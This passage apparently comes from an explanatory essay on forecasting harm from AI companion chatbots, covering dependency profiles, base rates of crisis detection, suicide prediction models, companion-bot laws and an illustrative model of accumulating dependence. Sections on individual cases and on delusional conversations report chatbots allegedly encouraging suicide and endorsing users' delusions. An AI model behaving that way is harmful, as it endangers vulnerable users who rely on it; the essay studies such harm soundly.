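The researchers distinguished between liking the chatbot and wanting it, because addiction research suggests that people can keep seeking something they enjoy less and less. They measured liking after every session by asking how likeable and engaging the chatbot was, and wanting once a week by asking about separation distress. They then fitted one straight line to each person's liking ratings and another to their wanting ratings, and grouped people by whether each line rose or fell.

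| Profile | Liking | Wanting | Share of participants | Share expected if the two were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned engagement | Up | Up | 45.2% | 40% |
| Aligned disengagement | Down | Down | 18.1% | 13% |
| Satiation | Up | Down | 13.8% | 19% |
| Dependency | Down | Up | 23.0% | 28% |

Nearly a quarter of participants wanted the AI more while liking it less. Wanting rose for about 68% of all participants and liking fell for about 41%, so if the two changes were independent, about 28% (0.68 × 0.41) would show both. The actual share is lower because wanting and liking tended to move together. The size of this dependency group is therefore not in itself evidence of addiction. Better evidence is that the pattern was more common among people who had a warm chatbot.

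### One additional person in 23

Kirk and colleagues express that difference as a number needed to harm (NNH), which is how many people must be exposed for one additional person to show the harm, on average:

NNH = 1 / (p₁ − p₀)

Here p₁ is the share of exposed people who had the profile, and p₀ is the share of the comparison group who had it. For warm chatbots compared with cold ones, the NNH was 23, which means p₁ was about 4.3 percentage points higher than p₀. The paper also gives an odds ratio of 1.28, which is p₁/(1 − p₁) divided by p₀/(1 − p₀). Together, these figures imply that roughly 21% of people had the profile with a cold chatbot and 25% with a warm one.

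About 800 people had a warm chatbot and 800 a cold one. With groups of that size, the usual 95% range for the difference is about 0.2 to 8.5 percentage points, so the NNH could be as low as 12 or as high as several hundred. The researchers used a one-sided test, so they checked only whether warmth makes the profile more common.

Emotional conversations with a warm chatbot had an NNH of 11, or about 9 percentage points, compared with political discussions with a cold one. Each group had only about 400 people, and the range for this NNH is roughly 7 to 30. An earlier version of the paper put the two NNHs at 20 and 12, so revising the analysis changed them much less than chance could.

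Neither number describes the risk of using a chatbot instead of not using one, because everyone in the trial had a chatbot.

### How many people warmth affected

Each participant in the trial had either a warm chatbot or a cold one that month, so nobody knows which profile the same person would have had with the other. Very different mixtures of people could produce the same 25% and 21%. An NNH of 23 therefore doesn't mean that warmth harms one person in 23 and has no effect on the other 22.

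| Chatbot with which a person would fit the dependency profile | Fewest affected by warmth | Outcomes unrelated | Most affected by warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one | 21 | 5 | 0 |
| Only a warm one | 4 | 20 | 25 |
| Only a cold one | 0 | 16 | 21 |
| Neither | 75 | 59 | 54 |

Each column describes 100 people. In all three, 25 would fit the profile with a warm chatbot and 21 with a cold one. But the number who would fit it only with a warm chatbot ranges from 4 to 25, because warmth may also keep some people from fitting it. For example, someone who finds a cold chatbot duller every week might stay interested in a warm one.

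If warmth never protects anyone, the first column is correct, and about five in six people who had a warm chatbot and fitted the profile would have fitted it anyway. In the last column, none of these people would have fitted the profile without the warmth. A participant who learned that she fitted the profile couldn't tell from the trial which column was closer to her own case.

Averages can also hide benefits. The trial found almost no average effect of warmth on emotional health, but the average would also be zero if one user in ten lost half a standard deviation, another gained as much, and the rest didn't change. Such effects would normally increase the spread of scores in the warm group by only about 2.5%, too little to distinguish from chance in raw scores from 800 people.

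### What the profiles measure

The profiles use only the direction of each line, so a person whose sadness rose from 20 to 21 on the 100-point scale counts as wanting the chatbot more, just like a person whose sadness rose from 20 to 80.

The line for wanting also comes from just four ratings. With one rating a week, the slope of the best-fitting line is:

Slope = 0.3 × (week 4 − week 1) + 0.1 × (week 3 − week 2)

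The last rating therefore strongly affects the slope. Someone who gave ratings of 42, 41, 40 and 50 became slightly less attached for three weeks and then sadder at the end, yet her slope is +2.3 points a week. Average distress rose mostly in that final week, so some people in the dependency group may simply have disliked saying goodbye.

Random variation adds to the problem. If a person's rating moves up or down by about 10 points a week for no lasting reason, her slope has a standard error of about 4.5 points a week, more than twice the average rise of 1.9. Kirk and colleagues reduced this noise with a statistical model that pulls each person's slope towards the average. But the average slope for wanting was positive, so a person whose ratings stayed flat would usually be given a rising line, and her label would depend partly on other people's ratings.

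There is some evidence that the distress rating reflects real distress. The earlier version of the paper reports that people who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot had an average rating of 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who didn't. This is better evidence for the level of the rating than for its rise or fall over four weeks.

That version also compares the gap between each person's wanting and liking slopes, which was 0.44 to 0.65 standard deviations larger in the companion-like conditions. If the slopes follow bell curves, a random person from those conditions would have a larger gap than a random person from the comparison group 62% to 68% of the time. The difference between conditions therefore doesn't depend only on counting rises and falls, though it still relies on the same four ratings.

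Each participant went through the month only once, so the trial can't show whether the same people would fit the dependency profile again. In the motion sickness simulator, by contrast, repeated sessions showed that most people kept the same type of curve. If the profiles are mostly noise, the table's middle column would be closer to the truth. Many people would change profile after switching chatbots, but many would also do so after repeating the month with the same one.

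Even a stable profile might not be harmful. Kirk and colleagues note that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment deepens. They see more reason for concern here because participants also felt less understood by the chatbot, by 1.7 points a week over the month. To call the profile a harm, researchers would still need to show that people with it end up worse off.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

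A pattern that holds across many users may be wrong for each of them. Suppose three users of AI companions each rate their loneliness from 0 to 100 for a week of lighter use and a week of heavier use.

| User | Lighter week | Heavier week |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | 1 hour, loneliness 30 | 2 hours, loneliness 25 |
| Emil | 4 hours, loneliness 50 | 5 hours, loneliness 45 |
| Fay | 7 hours, loneliness 70 | 8 hours, loneliness 65 |

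Between users, each extra hour goes with almost 7 more points of loneliness. Within each user, an extra hour goes with 5 fewer points. A one-time survey would pick up only the first pattern, and Emil would be wrong to conclude from it that his heavier weeks will be his lonelier ones. (Neither pattern shows whether the chatbot caused anything.)

A process is ergodic if averages across many people at one time match averages across one person's life. The psychologist Peter Molenaar argued in *A Manifesto on Psychology as Idiographic Science* (2004) that psychologists can't assume the processes they study are ergodic. A process is ergodic only if everyone follows the same statistical rules and those rules don't change over time.

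The shared-risk group meets both conditions, so about 10% of a member's months would be bad over many years. The concentrated-risk group fails the first condition because no member has an individual rate of 10%.

Average harm rates probably don't predict well how a companion will affect a particular user, because users differ and their reactions change as the novelty wears off. Fabes and colleagues point out that a model update, a paywall or a new content policy can also change how the relationship feels without the user knowing why.

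In *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research* (2018), Aaron Fisher, John Medaglia and Bertus Jeronimus compared group and individual statistics in six datasets with many measurements of each person. Averages for groups and individuals agreed fairly well, but the variance was two to four times as large within individuals as within groups. A forecaster who used the group's variance to estimate how much one person would fluctuate would have been far too confident. The datasets weren't about chatbots, so the ratio could be different for companion users.

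Individuals can change even when the overall percentage stays stable. *Living with AI Companions* reports that 40.2% of 331 continuing users described their chatbot as a supportive companion at the start and 42.3% did about a year later, but these may not be the same people. Other results from the study suggest considerable overlap, since people who began by using chatbots mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation higher on companionship use a year later than other users.

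### Proposed predictors

The simplest way to predict a user's score is to use her earlier score. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper on the four-week ChatGPT trial, reports that people who started one point higher in loneliness finished about 0.88 points higher. For emotional dependence, the figure was 0.76. The first dependence score came after a week of chatting, so a forecaster couldn't use it to advise someone who hadn't started chatting.

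Some traits added information beyond the starting score. People who had used companion chatbots before the trial finished more dependent, and those with a stronger tendency towards attachment or a habit of avoiding their emotions finished lonelier. Fang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory and didn't test the predictions on new people.

Trust in the chatbot and social attraction to it (seeing it as a friend) were also associated with greater dependence. Fang and colleagues measured both in a questionnaire at the end of the study, although Fabes and colleagues describe them as baseline characteristics that predicted dependence. People may have become dependent because they trusted the chatbot, or come to trust it because they relied on it. Either way, a forecaster would need to know how much a person trusted the chatbot at the start.

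Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in the chatbot, has a different weakness as a predictor. Guingrich and Graziano found that Replika users who wanted more social connection tended to anthropomorphise the chatbot more, and that those who did so reported a larger impact on their relationships. Participants rated this impact from harmful to helpful, with 4 as the neutral point. To calculate its size, the researchers ignored the direction:

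Size of impact = |rating − 4|

A person who rated the effect on her family life as 1 and a person who rated it as 7 both score 3. On this measure, anthropomorphism could help predict who will notice a change, but not whether the change will be good or bad.

Lonelier people and those in poorer mental health are an obvious concern, but in the earlier version of Kirk and colleagues' paper, existing AI use mattered more. Heavy AI users scored 11.4 points higher on separation distress than people who had rarely or never used AI, and 19.9 points higher on wanting AI companionship in future. Participants with poorer psychosocial health found the conversations less appealing but wanted AI companionship more afterwards, by about 3.2 points per standard deviation.

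*The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, 2025) surveyed 404 regular companion users and found that the personality trait neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, was the strongest predictor of loneliness. The full model, which also included problematic chatbot use, agreeableness, the size of a person's social network and a few other variables, accounted for about half of the variation in loneliness. Session length by itself did not significantly predict loneliness.

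Explaining half the variance in loneliness is a lot for a psychological survey but less impressive as a guide to one person. The model's typical error is only about 29% smaller than if everyone were given the average score. The figure also measures how well the model fits loneliness on the day of the survey, whereas a forecast would have to predict it months later.

Companion use seems to be a weak predictor of a user's well-being a year later. *Living with AI Companions* found no significant direct link between how intensively people used chatbots at the start and their later well-being, but it did find a small indirect link, because heavy users tended to remain heavy users. Added together, the two estimates predict that a user who starts one standard deviation above average in intensity will have well-being only about 0.06 standard deviations lower a year later, after adjusting for starting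 well-being.

### User types

A combination of traits might predict which users will be harmed, even if no single trait can. Liu and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort their 404 respondents into seven types.

| Type | Share | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate users | 23.0% | Low | Intermediate |
| Fulfilled dependent users | 18.3% | Below average | Highest |
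| Lonely light users | 14.6% | High | Intermediate |
| Lonely moderate users | 13.6% | High | Highest |
| AI-wary light users | 11.9% | Low | Lowest |
| Socially challenged frequent users | 10.9% | High | Intermediate |
| Disengaged light users | 7.7% | Average | Intermediate |

The two types of user with the most problematic use had different social lives. Fulfilled dependent users had long sessions and strong emotional engagement, but they also had adequate social lives and said the chatbot had improved their dealings with other people. Lonely moderate users had similar levels of problematic use but socialised little. A company that screened users only for problematic use would treat both groups alike.

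However, the boundaries between the types are weak. A silhouette score measures how much closer people are to members of their own cluster than to those of the nearest other cluster, on a scale from −1 to 1. The average here was −0.04, so people were, if anything, slightly closer to another cluster than to their own. This is odd because the algorithm assigns people to the nearest cluster centre. The researchers may have calculated the score from different variables than they used for sorting.

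The types differed significantly in loneliness and problematic use, but these were among the characteristics the researchers wanted the types to capture, so the differences don't show that a user's type can predict later harm. Liu and colleagues ask whether lonely light users might turn into socially challenged frequent users over time, which a single survey can't answer.

Other researchers have found different numbers of types. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (Sahandi and Banks, 2026) lists eight earlier typologies of people who use chatbots, voice assistants, robots and other devices, each with two to seven groups. Sahandi and Banks found five profiles among 467 people who used AI for social purposes, based on usefulness, closeness, the quality of the exchange and how far people believed the AI could feel. The profiles formed a continuum, from people who treated the AI as a useful object to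 those with an intimate bond. If users lie along a continuum, a score would describe them better than a type.

Users further along this continuum felt much more strongly that the AI met their need for closeness and care, but their profile was only weakly linked to loneliness. People could also form deep companionships with the AI without believing it had a mind, which is another reason to doubt that anthropomorphism alone could identify the most attached users.

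### Bad outcomes and harm caused by the chatbot

Even a perfect forecast of who will be lonely wouldn't identify the people whom a chatbot makes lonely. Three hypothetical users show the difference.

| User | Risk of a lonely month with a companion | Risk without one | Effect of the companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gwen | 40% | 40% | None |
| Hugo | 10% | 2% | 8 points higher |
| Iris | 40% | 50% | 10 points lower |

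A model fitted to companion users' outcomes would rank Gwen and Iris as high-risk and Hugo as low-risk. The ranking would help a company decide whom to offer a counsellor's phone number. It would be a bad basis for deciding whose access to restrict, because losing the companion would not help Gwen and would make Iris worse off. Only Hugo, the user ranked low-risk, would benefit.

Most of the proposed predictors are about the first kind of question. Neurotic people tend to be lonelier whether or not they use chatbots, so neuroticism may only pick out people like Gwen. To find people like Hugo, researchers have to check whether a chatbot's effect differs between groups of users, a difference statisticians call an interaction.

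Liu and colleagues found that longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who felt strongly drawn to someone close to them, but not among those who felt less drawn. The result only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049), and participants had chosen their own session lengths.

Randomised trials provide better evidence. In the ChatGPT trial, people with high early dependence finished less dependent with an engaging voice than with text, and with assigned personal topics than with open-ended conversation. An engaging voice might help some people who seem most at risk. But Fang and colleagues measured early dependence a week into the trial, when the assigned chatbot could already have influenced it. In the later version of their paper, they also reported no significant average effect of the assigned conditions on dependence, so a new trial is needed to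 confirm these subgroup differences.

The largest search for interactions, reported in the earlier version of Kirk and colleagues' paper, consisted of 104 tests of whether a warm chatbot combined with emotional conversation affected some kinds of people more than others. No result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. By contrast, 33 of 34 tests linking personal characteristics directly to outcomes remained significant. Heavy users and AI enthusiasts became more attached than other people with both warm and cold chatbots.

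The trial could still have missed real differences between groups of users. When two groups are equal in size, the standard error of the difference between their effects is twice that of the average effect. The trial could therefore detect a difference only if it was at least about twice the smallest detectable average effect, and the correction for 104 tests raised that threshold further.

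## Forecasting rare and severe harm

Emotional dependence can build over weeks, but a suicidal crisis or an episode of psychosis or mania may begin suddenly. Psychosis changes how a person thinks, believes and feels, while mania brings grandiose ideas, more energy and less need for sleep, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*.

Because these crises are rare, researchers have few cases from which to learn the warning signs. The motion sickness models were also least accurate at forecasting sudden escalation.

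### What companies have counted

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the most detailed company figures. The last column of the table assumes 800 million weekly users, as the Australian Psychological Society does.

| Signs in conversations | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages | Users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
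| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap because one person can show several kinds of signs. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) and Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* describe later safeguards but don't report what share of users are in crisis, so the October 2025 rates remain the main ones available.

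OpenAI counted signs of distress in text. It didn't diagnose anyone or report what happened to these users afterwards, and some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot. The rates also don't show whether ChatGPT caused any of the distress.

The rates are uncertain even as counts of signs. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.1% of users, those errors would make up two thirds of the published 0.15%, unless the company corrected for them. OpenAI acknowledges that small differences in measurement can change the results significantly, and that its estimates may change materially.

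### Why most alarms are false

Suppose 1.5 in every 1,000 users are in crisis in a given week, and a company tests everyone with software that catches 80% of the people in crisis and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Among a million users, 1,500 are in crisis, and the test catches 1,200 of them. It also flags about 49,900 of the other 998,500, so only 2.3% of the roughly 51,000 people flagged are in crisis.

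The calculation is shorter in odds:

Odds after a flag = odds before × (share caught / share wrongly flagged)

Before a flag, the odds that a person is in crisis are about 1 to 666. The fraction in brackets, called the positive likelihood ratio, is 0.80/0.05, or 16, so a flag raises the odds to about 1 to 42. A flagged person is much more likely to be in crisis than they seemed before the flag, but is still probably not in crisis.

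| Users in crisis | Share caught | Share wrongly flagged | Flagged per million tested | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 80% | 5% | 51,000 | 2.3% |
| 0.15% | 95% | 5% | 51,000 | 2.8% |
| 0.15% | 80% | 0.5% | 6,200 | 19% |
| 5% | 80% | 5% | 88,000 | 46% |

Catching more of the people in crisis barely changes the share of correct flags, because nearly all flags fall on the much larger group who aren't in crisis. Reducing false alarms helps far more. For half the flags to be correct, the test could wrongly flag only about 0.12% of the people who aren't in crisis.

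Testing only a higher-risk group also helps, but it misses people in crisis outside that group. If a group with a 5% crisis rate made up 1% of users, it would contain 500 of the 1,500 people in crisis per million users. The test would catch 400 of those 500 and miss the other 1,100 people in crisis, including the 1,000 outside the group.

False alarms also accumulate if the company repeats the test every week. If each week's errors fell on people at random, about 93% of users who were never in crisis would get at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If the errors always fell on the same people, the figure would stay at 5%. For example, someone who often writes crime fiction might be flagged repeatedly.

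### Suicide prediction in medicine

Doctors and statisticians have tried for decades to predict suicide using diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 64 models from five countries, covering more than 14 million participants, according to HCPLive's *Suicide prediction models show significant innaccuracy*. The models sorted people by risk well, but for most models, under 1% of the people flagged later died by suicide, according to SMI Adviser, a US information service on serious mental illness.

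A model can identify a high-risk group even when most people in that group are not harmed. In *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits*, Simon and colleagues applied their model to visits to US mental health specialists. Its AUROC for suicide death was 0.86, and the 5% of visits with the highest scores accounted for 48% of the deaths. But of every 1,000 patients with scores that high, about 54 attempted suicide within 90 days and two or three died by suicide.

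Predictions that a patient will die by suicide are even less likely to be right over shorter periods, because fewer people die in a week than in six months. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization* reports a newer model that used clinical notes and social circumstances. Among the 5% of patients it rated most at risk, 0.19% died by suicide within seven days and 1.6% within 180 days.

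More detailed data about timing hasn't improved predictions much either. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* compared a simple model with one that used a much richer history of each patient's care. When each model flagged the top 1% of scores, the simple one caught 16% of suicide attempts, and about 10% of its flags were correct. The complex one caught 18%, and about 11% of its flags were correct. Conversations might contain more recent signs of a crisis than medical records do, but a company would have to show this by tracking what happens to the users it flags.

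Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, combined 53 studies covering 35 million records. The algorithms identified 45% to 82% of the people who later died by suicide or needed hospital treatment for self-harm, and wrongly flagged 5% to 9% of the others. Spittal and colleagues then calculated how a typical algorithm, with a likelihood ratio of 10, would perform in different groups over a year.

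| Group and outcome | Share with the outcome in a year | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| General population, suicide | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| People discharged after self-harm, suicide | 2% | 17% |
| People discharged after self-harm, further self-harm | 16% | 66% |

The algorithm is equally good in all three rows. A high share of correct flags can therefore be due entirely to which people were studied. In one study in the review, the researchers had selected the 600 children so that 47% had harmed themselves, and 90% of the flags were correct. If only 1.5% of the children had harmed themselves, about 14% of the same test's flags would have been correct.

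Similarly, *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* tested models on higher-risk patients who had also filled in questionnaires. It reports that the models caught two thirds of the attempts made within a month, and that about 30% of the flags were correct. That was only a little more than twice the share expected from flagging these patients at random.

### When a weak forecast is still useful

Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for finding people at risk or deciding who gets treatment. They recommend assessing the needs of everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm and offering all of them effective aftercare.

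Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, had already objected to this way of judging a model. They argue that the acceptable share of false alarms depends on what happens after a flag. If B is the benefit of responding to someone in crisis and C is the cost of responding to someone who isn't, a response is worthwhile when the probability of a crisis exceeds this threshold:

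Threshold = C / (B + C)

If 2.3% of alarms are correct, there are about 42 false alarms for every correct one, so responding is worthwhile only if a correct response does at least 42 times as much good as a false alarm does harm. A link to a helpline could easily meet that standard if it sometimes prevents a death. Sending the police to someone's home probably wouldn't, because a visit can frighten or endanger a person who is well.

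Seyedsalehi and Fazel cite an economic study that estimated how often flags must be correct for two treatments to be cost-effective in US primary care. The table compares that study's thresholds with the results for Simon and colleagues' top 5%.

| | Suicide attempts | Suicide deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Needed for a safety plan and phone calls | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Needed for cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.7% | 0.2% |
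| Observed in Simon and colleagues' top 5% | 5.4% | 0.26% |

The model passes every threshold, although the comparison is rough because its patients were seeing mental health specialists. The thresholds also assume that the treatment works. Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no study that had tested whether using a suicide prediction model improves patients' outcomes.

In a later review, *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic about the models than Spittal and colleagues, but they also found serious weaknesses. Of the 167 models they examined, researchers had tested only 14 on new data. Five of the 14 had adequate discrimination and calibration, including those by Simon and colleagues. But Simon and colleagues' models for suicide death overestimated the risk two- to fourfold for patients in the top 0.5% of predicted risk, the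 group a clinic would be most likely to act on.

Most of this dispute is about what would be used instead of a predictive model. A hospital has little need to rank patients by risk unless it can't help them all. Then someone has to choose, and a doctor's unaided judgement may be no better than a model's. A chatbot company can show millions of people a helpline link at almost no cost, but it can't give them all a counsellor.

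### What individual cases can establish

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The Australian Psychological Society reports that his family alleges ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026) describes a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

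A single case can provide evidence that a chatbot can cause harm in a particular way. Chat records may show that a chatbot encouraged a suicidal person or discouraged them from seeking help, and they may show the order of events. Even one such case is useful, because a company can fix a dangerous response without knowing how common it is. For psychosis or mania, a case is stronger evidence if the symptoms fade when the person stops using the chatbot and return when they resume.

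The fact that someone used ChatGPT before dying by suicide is, on its own, weak evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the death. At the general-population rate that Spittal and colleagues use, about 80,000 of 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if ChatGPT affected none of them. This figure is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the general population in age and country. Many of these people would have used ChatGPT shortly before they died, so what the chatbot wrote and how the person responded are more informative than the fact that they used it.

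Lawsuits can't establish how often such harm happens. Lawyers and journalists choose cases with clear records and relatives willing to speak, and nobody knows how many similar cases never reach them. A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a court that upheld them would settle only who was responsible for one death.

Cases of benefit are even less likely to come to light, because someone a chatbot persuaded to call a friend has no reason to sue. At the rate above, ChatGPT would cause about 800 deaths a year if it raised every user's risk of suicide by 1%, or prevent about 800 if it lowered the risk by 1%, and a collection of tragic cases could look the same either way.

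Existing trials can't settle the matter. Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial had about 2,000 participants, among whom the general-population rate implies 0.015 suicides.

### What companies do and laws require

Companies already scan conversations for signs of a crisis. Anthropic's automated systems can trigger a banner in its Claude app with links to helplines. The banner can also appear when a user asks how to help someone else or writes fiction about suicide, so counting banners would overstate the number of users in crisis. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes another inexpensive response, a short digital safety plan that the user fills in.

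In May 2026, OpenAI introduced "safety summaries", temporary notes that let ChatGPT connect warning signs from separate conversations. OpenAI reports that the summaries improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in difficult test scenarios about suicide and self-harm. This measures how ChatGPT responds after warning signs appear, and doesn't show whether it can predict which users will later be in crisis.

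Twelve US states have passed laws on companion chatbots, and all of them require companies to detect expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer users to help (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii are in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon will also require a stronger response to repeated or severe signs. Companies can meet all of these duties without forecasting a crisis before the user expresses it.

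California added protections for children in September 2026 with Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. Its main duties start in July 2027. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies will have to alert parents to a threat of self-harm. But under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company that finds a credible and imminent threat must either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child direct access to a crisis helpline.

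Adam's Law also limits children by default to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day. These limits apply to every child, so they don't require identifying which children are at risk, but they also restrict the many who would not have been harmed.

In October 2026, New York enacted wider restrictions on how chatbots may behave towards children (ABC News, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). There is still disagreement over which products such laws cover. McQue found technology companies trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

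China requires a more intrusive response. Since 15 July 2026, companies that detect a crisis such as suicidal intent have had to intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*. If companies used the test in the example above, about 98% of these notifications would be false alarms, and each could reveal private conversations to a relative.

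An earlier draft went further and required a human to take over the conversation whenever a user clearly raised self-harm (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). If 0.15% of a service's 100 million weekly users did so, staff would have to take over conversations with 150,000 people a week.

Some new data will come from California, where companies must report how many crisis referrals they issued each year, starting in July 2027. But *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025) doesn't require them to report how many different people received a referral, how many users they had, or how many of the referrals went to someone in crisis. A company that sent ten referrals to one person would report the same number as a company that sent one each to ten people.

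## What an accumulation model of companion use would look like

Emotional dependence, unlike a sudden crisis, is the kind of gradual change that an accumulation model describes. There seems to be no published model of this kind for dependence on AI companions, so the one below is an illustration with invented numbers. It moves in weekly steps and has a single state, such as a dependence score that was 0 before the user's first conversation:

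State next week = a × state this week + k × exposure this week

Here k is the person's gain and a is the share of the state that carries over from one week to the next. The time constant lengthens as a increases. Oman's equations have two paths and use continuous time, but they are based on the same idea.

### Two users who settle at the same level

User A reacts strongly and recovers quickly, with k = 1 and a = 0.5. User B reacts weakly and recovers slowly, with k = 0.3 and a = 0.85. Both start at 0 and have an exposure of 1 every week. The state stops rising when the weekly addition equals the weekly loss:

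Settled level = k × exposure / (1 − a)

This is 1/0.5 for A and 0.3/0.15 for B, so both settle at 2.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 week of use | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| After 4 weeks | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| After 12 weeks | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Settled level | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 weeks after stopping | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| 12 weeks after stopping | 0.0 | 0.3 |

In a one-month study, A would appear almost twice as dependent as B, although both are heading for the same level and B will take much longer to recover. If B's gain were 0.4, B would even rank below A after four weeks, at 1.3, but would eventually settle at 2.7, well above A.

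Most of the companion trials lasted three or four weeks. In that time, A reaches 94% of its eventual rise and B only 48%. If many real users resemble B, the trials measured about half the effect that steady use would eventually have on them.

### When a worse state leads to more use

So far, exposure has stayed at 1 whatever the user's state. But someone who feels more dependent may open the app more often. Let each unit of the state add g to the week's exposure:

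Exposure = 1 + g × state

Putting this into the original equation gives:

State next week = (a + k × g) × state this week + k

Feedback therefore has the same effect as a larger carried-over share. Once a + k × g reaches 1, feedback adds back at least as much as drains away, and the state grows without limit. For both users this happens at g = 0.5.

| g | Settled level, both users | User A after 4 weeks | User B after 4 weeks |
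|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.0 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | None | 4.0 | 1.2 |

After four weeks, B's state is nearly the same in all three rows, so a one-month study could hardly distinguish a version of B whose state will settle at 2 from one whose state will never settle.

Real use can't grow forever, because people have to sleep and many have to work. The app could also stop the growth by limiting use. If it capped exposure at 2, both users would settle at 4 for any g of 0.25 or more. Feedback can also be negative, if feeling worse leads people to use the chatbot less. With g = −0.25, both users would settle at about 1.3.

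Feedback is hard to detect in records of ordinary use. With g = 0.25, A's state follows exactly the same path as that of a user with no feedback, a gain of 1 and a carried-over share of 0.75. Their paths differ only when something outside their control fixes their exposure. If an outage cut both users off when their states were at 4, A's state would fall to 0.3 after four weeks and the other user's to 1.3.

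The best evidence of feedback comes from *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, in which Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn surveyed adults four times, four months apart. They report that people who felt more emotionally isolated went on to use chatbots more for social purposes, and that increased use in turn predicted more isolation. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, 979 of the 2,149 adults completed all four surveys.

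When Folk and Dunn used a broader measure of social connection, they found only half of this loop. Less connected people still increased their chatbot use, but the increase didn't predict a further loss of connection. Folk and Dunn call these analyses exploratory. Average use also stayed about the same over the year, which makes runaway feedback unlikely for most people, though a few users could have used chatbots more and more while others quit.

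Use may also lead to more use by changing whom people want to talk to. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) revisits the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, which asked people before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. Among those who had daily personal conversations with ChatGPT, the preference for humans fell by 10.3% and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Non-personal conversations had little effect on these preferences. The trial assigned topics at random, so this is fairly good evidence that personal conversations shift preferences, though it doesn't show that people then acted on them.

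### A model of delusional conversations

Researchers have fitted a close relative of the illustrative model to real chats. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. Software labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion. The model then tracked how earlier delusional messages influenced later ones:

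Influence now = e^(−λ) × (previous influence + new delusional messages)

The term e^(−λ) has the same function as a. Each person also has a gain, which converts the influence into a change in the odds that the next message will be delusional. The table shows the effect of one delusional message for a person with average gains. The half-life is the number of later messages the affected party (user or chatbot) sends by the time the influence has halved.

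| Influence | Multiplies the odds for the next message by | Half-life, in messages |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| User on own later messages | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.6 | 2.5 |

Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot, while the chatbot's effect on them was weaker and lasted longer. This is the same contrast as between users A and B. The largest influence over whole conversations was the chatbot's effect on its own later messages. A model that left out the chatbot's influence on users fit the data much worse.

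Mehta and colleagues suggest that similar methods could help monitor over-attachment, but their model would need several changes first. It resets every influence to zero at the start of each conversation, so nothing carries over from one week to the next. It also lets people differ in gain but not in how fast the influence fades, so it can't represent a pair like A and B.

The evidence is also limited. All 19 people had come to harm, and most human raters disagreed with the software on about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional. The researchers compared the two models on the same messages they had used to fit them, so they did not test how well either model predicts new messages. They also warn against using the method to screen or diagnose people.

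### Part by part against motion sickness

The table lists the parts of the hybrid motion sickness model and their nearest equivalents for companion use.

| Part | Motion sickness | Companion use |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Recorded motion | Time, frequency, topic and warmth, with no common unit |
| Shared conflict stage | Gap between sensed and expected motion | Possibly a gap between expected and actual replies |
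| Accumulation | Fast and slow paths, over minutes | Unknown number of paths, probably over days to months |
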